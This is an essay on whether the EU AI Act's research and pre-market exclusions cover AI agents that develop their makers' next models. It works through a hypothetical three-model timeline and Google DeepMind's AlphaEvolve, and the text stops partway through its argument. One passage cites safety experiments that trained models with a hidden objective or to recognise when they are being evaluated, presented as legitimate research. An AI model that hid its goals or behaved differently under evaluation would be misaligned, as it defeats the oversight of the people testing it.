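# The EU AI Act's research and development exclusions and AI agents that build successor models

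## What the EU AI Act regulates and when its duties begin

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, by their capabilities. Companies that supply AI in the Union must comply wherever they are headquartered.

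The EU AI Act excludes AI made only for scientific research, and it also excludes research, testing and development before a release. Both exclusions are easy to apply to a university experiment, or to a prototype that a company builds, tests and then sells. They are harder to apply to leading AI companies, which now use AI agents to design, program and test their next models. These agents are models joined to software that lets them write and run code for long stretches without a person directing each step. Development done this way has no obvious end. A company can use a new model internally for months before any customer sees it, and by then the model may be helping to train its own replacement. Whether such development can stay outside the Act indefinitely depends on what the Act's duties apply to and when they begin.

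### A product law with two starting events

The AI Act is one of Europe's product-safety laws, like those covering toys, lifts and medical devices. These laws start to apply when a manufacturer supplies the finished product to someone. Before then, the manufacturer may build and test prototypes, subject to any other laws that apply. The AI Act follows the same pattern, with adjustments for software that its maker may use without selling it.

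The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Act has no general definition of an AI model, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* describes a model as an essential component of a system, which becomes a system only when a developer adds something further, such as a user interface. An AI agent is therefore a system, because it combines a trained network, which is the model, with the software, tools and permissions that let it act.

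A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. The Act covers these models in a separate chapter.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. One company can be both, for instance when its employees use a system it built.

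"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays, so a free download from a company's website can count. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own loan officers puts it into service when they start to rely on it, even though the bank never sells a copy.

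Putting into service applies only to AI systems, while placing on the market also applies to general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a), which sets out whom the Act binds, mentions both events for providers of systems but only placing on the market for providers of general-purpose models. The definition of putting into service refers only to AI systems, as does the part of the definition of a provider that covers putting into service. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* is a word-for-word copy of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (the version with all amendments included). In it, Article 1 provides for rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose models it provides only for rules on placing them on the market.

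This pattern is so regular that it is probably deliberate, and it matters a great deal for a model that a company uses but does not release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how a company could argue that using a model internally does not trigger the model rules, because nobody can put a model into service in the legal sense. It finds the argument unpersuasive because a model that does useful work inside a company is almost always part of a system.

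Not every duty begins with one of these two events. Some of the Act's prohibitions cover the use of a system as well as its supply, and deployers have their own duties once they start using certain systems. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union when their system's output is used inside it. But the duties of a new model's developer ordinarily begin when it supplies the model.

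### The texts on research and internal use

Four passages bear directly on AI that builds AI.

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems or models, or to their output, if someone "specifically developed" them, and put them into service, for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This scientific research exclusion has no time limit.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This pre-market exclusion covers activities during a certain period, whereas Article 2(6) covers systems and models made for a certain purpose. The pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Other Union law still applies to the excluded activities.

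The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) has its own exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A model within the exception is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so the chapter on such models does not apply to it.

Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and then makes that system available or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The model duties should not apply, however, when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that the use does not affect individual people's rights and the processes are not "essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" (the internal-process exemption). The recital then adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class,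 "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It replaced two paragraphs of Article 2 and added one, and in Article 3 it reworded one definition and inserted two. None of these changes concerns research. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which prints old wording beside new, shows paragraphs 6 and 8 unchanged since 2024, and the definition in Article 3(63) is also the same. This is little evidence of what the legislature thinks of AI agents, because the amendment was targeted mostly at late technical standards and the burden on smaller firms. The 2024 wording therefore still governs practices that hardly existed when the Union adopted it.

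### What a recital can do

Three of the four passages are articles, and one is a recital, which carries less legal weight. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of a Union law, where the legislature gives its reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on the information site euaiact.com, states the usual position that a recital is not binding by itself, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from an article or reading it in a way that clearly contradicts its wording.

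A recital can settle a choice between two plausible readings of an article, but it cannot create a duty or an exemption that no article supports. Recital 25, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the purpose of the research exclusions as supporting innovation, respecting the freedom of science and not undermining research and development. A court deciding how broadly to read "scientific research" would start from those aims.

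Recital 97 comes close to that limit with both its internal-process exemption and its sentence about systemic-risk models, since neither appears in an article. A company that relies on the exemption has to connect it to binding text, most naturally the phrase "placing on the market", by arguing that purely internal use is not supply. A regulator who wants to apply "always" to an unreleased model must likewise find an operative provision that the word helps to interpret.

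### Tiers of duty, dates and fines

A company's duties under the Act vary greatly with the risk tier of its product. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four tiers. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. The second covers high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots, or systems with a listed sensitive use, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. The third covers systems with transparency duties, under which people must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. All other systems carry minimal or no risk, and their makers have very few duties under the Act.

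The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from its risk tiers. Their providers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the content used for training and follow a policy for complying with copyright law.

Extra duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its evaluated capabilities, number of users and access to tools. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess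 and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 gives providers a way to show that they comply. However, the European Parliament points out that only formal standards bring a legal presumption of conformity, and the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026.

The table shows the maximum fines and the dates after the 2026 amendment, which postponed the high-risk rules. The dates come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and the maximum fines for systems come from Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts, and the percentage is of worldwide annual turnover.

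| Tier | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; the ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems, regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market from 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
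| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | 2 August 2025; models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3%, since 2 August 2026 |

The bottom row matters most for a developer of advanced AI. An agent that writes training code does not obviously match any use on the high-risk list, so the developer would have few duties if the Act covered only the agent system. If the Act also covered the model inside it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the developer would have to complete the full set of evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports.

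### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act's rules, ignoring a request for documents or answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model for an evaluation, or failing to carry out measures the Commission has requested. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the 3 per cent ceiling on fines is €600 million.

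The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that these powers include evaluating a model before its release in the region, and that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after cyber incidents involving their models. However, Article 101 concerns "providers of general-purpose AI models", and a company becomes such a provider by placing a model on the market. It is therefore unclear whether the powers cover a developer that has never released a model in the Union. If a developer already has one model on the market there, it is a provider, but it is still open to argument whether the Commission may also ask about its unreleased models.

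In 2026, the European Union gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, powers over AI systems as well. Under an amended Article 75 and the new Articles 75a to 75d, the Office is the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group. It also supervises these companies when they deploy their own systems. The Office can demand access to such a system and an explanation of it, order the company to preserve data, and inspect business premises in the Union. If a company does not cooperate, the Office can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day.

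An in-house research agent running on the developer's own model closely fits that description. However, these provisions only determine who enforces the Act, and do not extend it to systems that Article 2 excludes.

### Models A, B and C

A hypothetical company with its research staff and computers in the Union develops three general-purpose models in succession, each trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and more capable than the one before.

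| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | The company releases Model A in the Union, as a chat product and through a programming interface for other businesses. |
| 1 September 2026 | It finishes training Model B and begins to test it. |
| 15 September 2026 | Employees start to use Model B every day for coding and research. No customer has access. |
| 1 October 2026 | Agents running on Models A and B begin work on Model C. They propose experiments, write training code and test the results. |
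| 16 November 2026 | The main training run of Model C starts. The agents watch over it and repair faults as they arise. |
| 1 April 2027 | The company plans to decide whether to release Model C, keep it for internal use, or move straight on to its successor. |

The company placed Model A on the market on 2 March 2026, after the model rules had begun to apply, so it has had to meet the duties for a general-purpose model with systemic risk since that day. The Commission has been able to fine the company for breaches since 2 August. If the company releases Model C in 2027, the same duties will apply to that model no later than the day of release.

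How the Act applies between those two releases is open to argument. Model B is complete and does valuable work, but the company has not supplied it to anyone outside. The agents are AI systems in daily use for research. Model C is clearly under development, but a released model and an unreleased one are doing much of that work. If the company decides in April to keep Model C and start on a Model D, the same situation could recur with stronger models and no release.

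When, if ever, does the Act begin to apply to this continuous work? It might apply from 15 September, when Model B went from being tested to being used, or from 1 October, when the agents began work on its successor. It may also not apply to anything until a release. The answer also depends on whether the Act would cover Model B itself, the agent systems that run on it, or only the finished Model C.

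## Models built only to be studied

### How research came to be excluded

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no exclusion for research. A university that built a diagnostic system and used it in a study could have become a provider, with all the duties that apply to a high-risk system. Bogucki, Engler and Perarnaud studied the draft for the think tank CEPS and concluded that the Act would benefit from exemptions to promote scientific research.

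The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added two exclusions in December 2022. One covered AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covered any research and development activity on AI systems and did not mention release. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 limited the exclusion of research activity to the time before a system reaches the market or enters service, and it kept testing in real-world conditions subject to the Act. It would also have let the Commission adopt further rules to prevent abuse of the exclusion, but the final Act does not include that power.

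A draft from shortly before the Act's adoption, still online at Algolia's AI Act site, contains both exclusions in nearly their present wording, as paragraphs 5a and 5b of Article 2. By then the exclusions covered models as well as systems, because the negotiators had agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models. The phrase "scientific research and development" therefore dates from when the exclusion covered only systems, and the negotiators extended the exclusion to models without adapting the phrase.

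Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and Recital 25 of the Act gives respect for freedom of science as a reason for the exclusions. The recital, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats AI made solely for scientific research separately from "product-oriented research, testing and development activity", which is outside the Act only until the resulting system or model goes on the market or into service. Any other AI system remains subject to the Act when someone uses it for research, and all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

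These rules suit a scientist who builds a model to learn something and an engineer who builds a product to sell. The recital does not mention AI that does the engineer's work. Critics doubted that research and product development were easy to separate even for human researchers. Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued that the draft failed to acknowledge how modern research mixes disciplines and brings together public and private bodies, according to Aalborg University's seminar announcement, *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023). Her paper's title asked whether the exemption was a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", which means escaping a rule by exploiting its gaps or ambiguities.

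### Deliberately faulty models and small transparent ones

The best candidates for the scientific research exclusion are models that nobody would want as a product. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular fault so that they can study it and test remedies. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an Apollo Research memorandum on AI that companies use without releasing it, gives several examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and then audited it. In another, researchers trained a model to recognize when it was being evaluated, so that they could test a method for altering that awareness.

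Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network computes its answers, also build models only to study them. OpenAI, for example, trained models with an architecture like that of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the remaining computations much easier to disentangle. These models are far weaker than the company's products.

Article 2(6) requires the model or system to be "specifically developed" for research. Pistillo reads this as development exclusively for that purpose. The small interpretability models easily meet this condition. A model organism may not, because researchers often make one by further training a model that its developer already sells. The better view is that the altered version is a separate model, and the fault that distinguishes it exists only for study. Otherwise Article 2(6) would cover hardly any experiments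 on large models, since few laboratories can afford to train one from scratch for an experiment.

The Act defines "put into service" only for systems, so the phrase is an awkward fit for a model, but this matters little here. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) interprets Article 2(6) as covering a finished system in use for research, and the pre-market exclusion as covering a system still under development. On that reading, a model organism is outside the Act both while researchers train it and when they experiment on it. If the experiments do not amount to putting it into service, the pre-market exclusion continues to apply.

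The strictest condition is "sole purpose", which applies to both development and use. Meszaros and colleagues illustrate it with medical examples. A university that develops a system to analyse cancer images in the laboratory, and never uses it on patients, is outside the Act. The exclusion does not cover a university that buys a company's lung-cancer system and uses it only for research, because the company developed the system for diagnosis. Meszaros and colleagues could not settle the case of developers who start building a melanoma detector for a hospital, change their minds midway and use the finished system only for research. On a literal reading, the exclusion does not apply because part of the development had another aim, but Meszaros and colleagues find that result illogical.

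A purpose can also change in the other direction, when a model built for study turns out to have commercial value. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the model would then lose its exclusion retroactively. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, think it is practically impossible to check a trained model's compliance back to its origin. Recital 25 suggests a workable answer, at least by analogy, since the duties for product-oriented research begin when its results are released. On that reading, the earlier research would not become a breach. But the new provider would need technical documentation and a summary of the training content, which a laboratory with poor records might struggle to produce.

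Publication is a more common problem. Pistillo quotes Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the exemption probably ends with any public release, because a release is unlikely to have research as its only purpose. If they are right, researchers lose the exclusion when they follow good scientific practice and put a faulty model online so that others can repeat their experiment. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn that the Act's duties could apply to researchers in many more cases than they realise. The later position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* applies the same argument to the major AI conferences. Kostov (2026), in *„Privilegien“ bei der Erforschung maschinellen Lernens*, adds that machine learning researchers value putting results into practice and have trouble reproducing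 findings. Researchers may therefore feel pressure to comply with the Act even when it does not bind them.

Hacker's argument seems too broad when applied to a university. Supplying a model counts as making it available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", so a university that posts a model organism for other scientists has a defence even without Article 2(6). Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, a non-profit body can engage in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends. An AI company that posts the same model has a weaker defence because it operates in a business context.

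### A comparison with chemicals law

The Act does not define "scientific". Pistillo starts from the contrast in Recital 25 between scientific and product-oriented research. A system made solely for scientific research stays outside the Act after people begin to use it, whereas one made for product-oriented research comes under the Act at that point.

To tell the two kinds of research apart, Pistillo draws on a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation. The table gives REACH's definitions, examples from European Chemicals Agency guidance, and the AI counterparts Pistillo suggests.

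| | Scientific research and development | Product and process orientated research and development |
|---|---|---|
| REACH definition | Scientific experimentation, analysis or chemical research "under controlled conditions", in a volume of less than one tonne per year | Scientific development "related to product development or the further development of a substance" |
| Agency's examples | Laboratory-scale experiments; routine quality control at laboratory scale | Scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or in full production; investigating uses for a substance |
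| Pistillo's AI counterparts | Model organisms; models trained for interpretability research | Training methods that repair weaknesses in current AI systems; better use of graphics processors |

Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, one of scale and one of purpose. Scientific research is done at laboratory scale, under controlled conditions, to experiment or analyse. Product-oriented research can run at full production scale, and in AI it would aim for more capable models, better products or a better training process. Model organisms and interpretability models count as scientific research under both tests, since researchers keep them in controlled settings and do not usually aim directly at making products more capable.

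He has doubts about both tests. Some research is clearly scientific and also very large. His main example is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where one team's paper announcing the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. Advanced AI may support science on that scale, and other EU laws describe scientific research without mentioning size. But a test based on purpose alone would be unclear, because an AI system might devise and test a new way for networks to learn as general science, and its developer might then base its next models on that method.

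CERN's collider is vast but tightly controlled, so it is a good objection to the one-tonne limit but a poor one to the requirement of controlled conditions. The chemicals agency says this requirement means having procedures to minimise or control people's exposure to the substance and the resulting risks. Applied to AI, it would treat a faulty model on isolated computers, whatever its size, more leniently than a small agent with wide access to a company's code and machines. The requirement also fits the reason for leniency towards research, which is that an accident in a controlled experiment should do limited damage.

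Even so, a court could easily ignore REACH. Its definitions serve its own rules, and the AI Act's research provisions do not refer to them. The one-tonne limit has no counterpart in AI. The nearest equivalent would be an amount of computation, which the Act uses to identify systemic-risk models but not to define research. REACH also exempts product-oriented research from registration for only five years, with possible extensions, and companies must notify the agency to get the exemption. The AI Act's research exclusions require no notification and have no time limit.

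### The wider meaning in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, points towards a much broader meaning of "scientific". Under its Recital 159, scientific research includes "technological development and demonstration, fundamental research, applied research and privately funded research". Michèle Finck's article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) draws a parallel between the GDPR and the AI Act, as Pistillo notes. If the term had this meaning in Article 2(6), most of what an AI company's research department does might qualify as scientific. But Pistillo also cites Finck for the narrower point that the Act does not exempt every AI system used for research. The GDPR comparison can widen the meaning of "scientific", but it does not affect the requirements of "specifically developed" and "sole purpose".

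The privacy regulators themselves read Recital 159 with some caution. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates them, published draft guidance for consultation in April 2026. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), scientific research has a broad meaning but not one beyond the common sense of the term. The guidelines set out six factors:

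- a methodical and systematic approach, normally with a hypothesis to test
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field
- verifiable results that the researchers share, for example by publishing them
- autonomy and independence, including freedom to choose the questions and publish the answers
- the aim of adding to society's general knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways

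Research that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific. An organisation that meets fewer must justify the label, and its case improves with each factor it meets. Research with a commercial aim can qualify. The EDPB accepts a pharmaceutical company's clinical trial of its own new drug as scientific research, because the trial also advances knowledge of the disease and the researchers publish the results. It rejects a retailer's analysis of its customers, because the analysis serves only the retailer's marketing. The EDPB's one AI example is a start-up that works with a university to study bias in generative models, has an independent ethics board and outside funding, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper.

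The guidelines do not cover the training of large models. *Comment on Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data for Scientific Research* (Manab, 2026), a doctoral researcher's response to the consultation, identifies this as the main gap and explains why such training fits the guidelines' factors badly. Developers generally train a large model to maximise its capability rather than to test a hypothesis. They often keep the data, weights and methods secret. The company that trains the model will also sell it, so its research is hard to separate from its product development.

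Manab also objects that organisations apply the factors only once, when they first call their work research. He gives the example of OpenAI, which promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and to assist, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Its principles of April 2026 contain no such promise. Manab does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and public statements are weak evidence of what its researchers were doing. But a laboratory can turn into a product company without any single date on which its research stopped being scientific.

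Article 2(6) has the same problem, since it refers to the purposes for which someone developed the AI and put it into service, and both may have happened long ago. The words "intended purpose" in the definition of putting into service offer a possible solution. If the company gives the system a new purpose, first using it for that purpose arguably puts it into service again, and the company would then have to justify the exclusion again.

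The EU may eventually define scientific research in legislation, at least for privacy law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to digital laws that would give the GDPR its first express definition of the term, according to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. The proposed definition is broad enough to include technological development and allow for commercial interests, but it requires research to follow ethical standards and aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing.

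On 20 February, the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a revised draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a Council compromise text appeared to have dropped the definition, and welcomed the change. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the two halves of the package had "diverged sharply". The half on AI had reached a provisional agreement on 7 May and has since become law, while the half containing the definition was still a proposal in June. As Meszaros and colleagues observe, Union law has no harmonised definition of scientific research, and the research exceptions in copyright law leave the concept equally vague.

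Even an agreed definition of scientific research in the GDPR would be of limited help to AI companies. The broad reading in Recital 159 is expressly for the purposes of that regulation. The GDPR also relaxes only some of its rules for scientific research, and only if the company adopts safeguards for the people whose data it uses. Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes what it covers from the whole Act without requiring safeguards, so a broad definition is much riskier there.

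Recital 25 of the AI Act distinguishes research by whether it is directed at a product. Under both the recital and Article 2(6), it doesn't matter who pays for the research or whether the researcher works for profit, so a company can do scientific research and a university can do product development. Bizzaro and Napolitano are therefore not quite right about the AI Act when they argue that both laws rely on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research. But their complaint about uncertainty is fair, because modern AI laboratories often do scientific research and product development in the same project.

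### An agent whose findings improve a commercial model

Suppose a company builds an agent only to do AI research. The agent forms hypotheses about how networks learn, runs experiments on small models and writes up the results. It has no customers, and no other department uses it. The company's engineers read its reports and apply the best findings to the next model they intend to sell.

The best argument for excluding this agent is that Article 2(6) concerns the purpose of the AI, not what people later do with the knowledge it produces. The agent's only task is to find things out. Nearly all successful machine learning research ends up in someone's product, including research on model organisms, which helps companies train and audit the models they sell. If later commercial use defeated the exclusion, almost no research in the field would qualify, even though the provision is meant to protect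 freedom of science. The words "and development" in Article 2(6) also suggest that the drafters expected some practical results. The EDPB's treatment of the drug trial supports the view that a project can be both scientific and commercially useful.

The best argument against exclusion is that research is not the agent's "sole" purpose. The company pays for the agent because it wants a better model to sell, so the agent has a commercial purpose from the first day, whatever its reports look like. Recital 25 has a separate category for product-oriented research, which would be nearly empty if a company could avoid it by assigning the work to a dedicated agent. The Court of Justice also usually reads exceptions to a general rule strictly. Finally, the agent compares badly with the start-up in the EDPB's examples, which had a university partner, an outside funder and a published paper. Here, the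 company chooses the agent's questions and keeps its answers secret.

The argument against the exclusion is stronger where the company directs the agent towards a particular product. "Sole purpose" must exclude some systems, and the natural candidate is a system whose assigned task is to improve a product. It cannot exclude every system whose results someone might profit from, because then even the model organisms would fail to qualify. Evidence of the agent's task would include who sets its questions, whether it has access to the code that trains the next model, and whether the company publishes what it finds. An agent that studies why networks generalise, and whose results appear in journals, has a good claim to the exclusion even if its owner later uses a finding, while an agent that searches for the training settings of the next commercial model does not.

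The agents working on Model C are product-directed in this sense, since their task is to build it. Even if the company decides in April 2027 to keep Model C for itself, that would hardly make the agents' work scientific. The REACH category covers the development of processes as well as products, including work to make production more efficient. A model that the company trains to speed up its own engineering is comparable to an improved production process.

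Article 2(6) also excludes the "output" of research-only AI, but a successor model trained by an excluded agent is better described as a new AI model with its own purpose, and it has to qualify for an exclusion by itself. Under Recital 12, outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. An agent's experimental report is plainly an output in this sense, and perhaps its code is too. If a successor model also counted as an output, a company could sell every model that such an agent trained without any duties under the Act.

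### A general-purpose model inside a research-only system

In practice, an agent consists of a general-purpose model and the software around it. The company may have written the software solely for scientific research but trained the model to do almost anything. Pistillo leaves open how Article 2(6) applies to this combination. He notes that the article refers to "AI systems or AI models", and that the "or" could mean that each is judged separately. On this reading, the Act would exclude the research-only system but still cover the general-purpose model it contains.

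The word "or" in Article 2(6) is weak evidence for treating the model and the software separately. The previous draft of that paragraph began with "AI systems and models", and Recital 25 still has "and", so the change was probably stylistic. Separate treatment is nevertheless the most sensible result, because the conditions of Article 2(6) concern how and why someone developed something, and the company developed the model and the software for different reasons.

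Treating the agent system separately from the general-purpose model would help the company very little, because the heavy duties apply to the model, not the system. The company's duties for Model A continue no matter how many research-only systems it builds around the model.

It is less certain that the Act covers Model B, because the company has never released it. The most direct argument for coverage relies on Recital 97, under which putting the agent system into service would count as placing Model B on the market. If the system is research-only, the company can reply that the Act does not apply to it, so using it cannot trigger any duties for the model. This reply has some support in the Act's wording, but its consequence is hard to accept, because a company could then keep its most capable model outside the Act just by giving its researchers a separate interface to it.

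The company could also cite Recital 109, which calls for proportionate duties on model providers and excludes people who "develop or use" models for scientific research. Because the wording is "or" rather than "and", the company could argue that using a general-purpose model for research is enough for the exclusion, whatever the model was built for. Pistillo seems right to reject this reading. He argues that it would make the recital depart from Article 2(6), which requires both development and use for research, and that the Court of Justice does not allow a recital to depart from an article in this way.

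If the company trained Model B as a possible product and only later kept it for its researchers, the model resembles the melanoma detector in Meszaros and colleagues' example. It would then fail the specific development condition if that condition is read literally, though there is the same doubt about whether that result is sensible. The company could have tried to avoid this doubt by recording before training that Model B was for scientific research only. But it would then have had to use the model only for that purpose, and its employees have also used it every day for coding since 15 September.

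## AlphaEvolve and the development of successor models

If the scientific research exclusion does not cover the agents that build Model C, the company can still rely on the pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8). AlphaEvolve, an existing coding agent, helps to show how far that exclusion reaches. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced it in May 2025. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models and searches for better algorithms. Google has used one of its results to train Gemini faster, so the agent has helped develop the models it runs on.

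### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a program that solves a problem, even if poorly, and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. Gemini then writes altered versions of the program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares this process to natural selection. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, a language model "mutates" some of the better ones, and the evaluator measures their fitness.

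Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes one round of this process. A prompt sampler assembles a prompt, and two models respond with new programs. Gemini Flash, the faster model, covers a wide range of ideas, while Gemini Pro, the more powerful one, makes deeper suggestions. Evaluators then check, run and score the programs, and a database stores them and selects which to include in later prompts. People choose the problem and supply the evaluator, but they don't have to judge the programs between rounds. The method works only where a computer can check the answer.

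The table shows what Google gained from using the agent in its own operations. The first four rows come from the announcement and the last two from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published a year later.

| Area | What AlphaEvolve improved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The rule by which Borg, Google's scheduling software, distributes work among machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
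| Chips | An arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, which had unnecessary bits | Google included the change in an upcoming version of its own AI chip, the TPU |
| Gemini training | The way a large matrix multiplication is split into smaller ones | That operation runs 23% faster, and training takes 1% less time |
| Code for graphics processors | FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
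| Caches | The rule for replacing data held in fast memory | Two days of work instead of months |
| Databases | The way Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data | 20% less writing to storage for each request |

A 1 per cent saving in training time is modest but worthwhile, because training a model like Gemini is so expensive. AlphaEvolve improved particular parts of a process that Google's engineers had designed. The agents in the running example do much more, since they propose the experiments for Model C and repair its training run. But Article 2(8) does not depend on how much of the work an AI system does, so both cases raise the same legal question.

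AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product as well as an internal tool. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) presented it to business customers in December 2025, when it was in private preview, and it became available to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) names several European companies among its users, including the chemicals group BASF, the chipmaker Infineon and the payments company Klarna. By May 2025 the new scheduling rule had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year, so Google was benefiting from the agent before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

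The scientific research exclusion would not cover AlphaEvolve, because research is not its sole purpose. Some of its work is scientific. Google DeepMind applied it to more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. But it also redesigns commercial chips and plans warehouse routes for customers. A developer of such an agent would have to rely on Article 2(8) instead.

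### An exclusion that restarts with every model

A company could argue from the wording of Article 2(8) that its AI-driven research is permanently outside the Act:

1. Every model has a phase before release, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on the model during that phase.
2. The company's agents are always working on a model in that phase. Since 1 October 2026 it has been Model C.
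3. When Model C is finished, the agents will move on to Model D, which will have its own phase before release.
4. The agents' work is therefore always outside the Act.

Much of this is right, and it also applies to ordinary industries. A carmaker's engineers always have an unreleased car in development, and product law does not treat their continuous work as evasion. The exclusion is also broad. Pistillo divides the development of a model into planning and experiments, pre-training on a large body of data, and post-training to improve the result. He leaves open whether Article 2(8) covers all of these or only some. The phrase "any research, testing or development activity" suggests that it covers them all, and it is hard to see what "development" could mean for a model if it excluded training.

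The exclusion probably also covers a model that the company never releases, although one could argue that work cannot be "prior to" an event that never happens. If the exclusion required an eventual release, a company that abandoned a failed prototype would lose the exclusion for work that was lawful when its engineers did it. No one could know during development whether the exclusion applied, because the company may not decide on a release until the model is finished.

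The conclusion still does not follow, because Model C, the model under development, is the object of the research, while the agents, with Models A and B inside them, are the tools that do it. The object is always excluded, since Model C is always unreleased and a Model D will replace it in that role, but this does not establish whether the tools are excluded.

### Why the exclusion covers the object and not the tool

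The wording of Article 2(8) supports this distinction. The provision excludes activity "regarding" systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market", and "their" refers to the systems or models that the activity is about. When agents running on Model A train Model C, the activity is about Model C. Model A has been on the market since 2 March 2026, and using it as a research tool does not change that.

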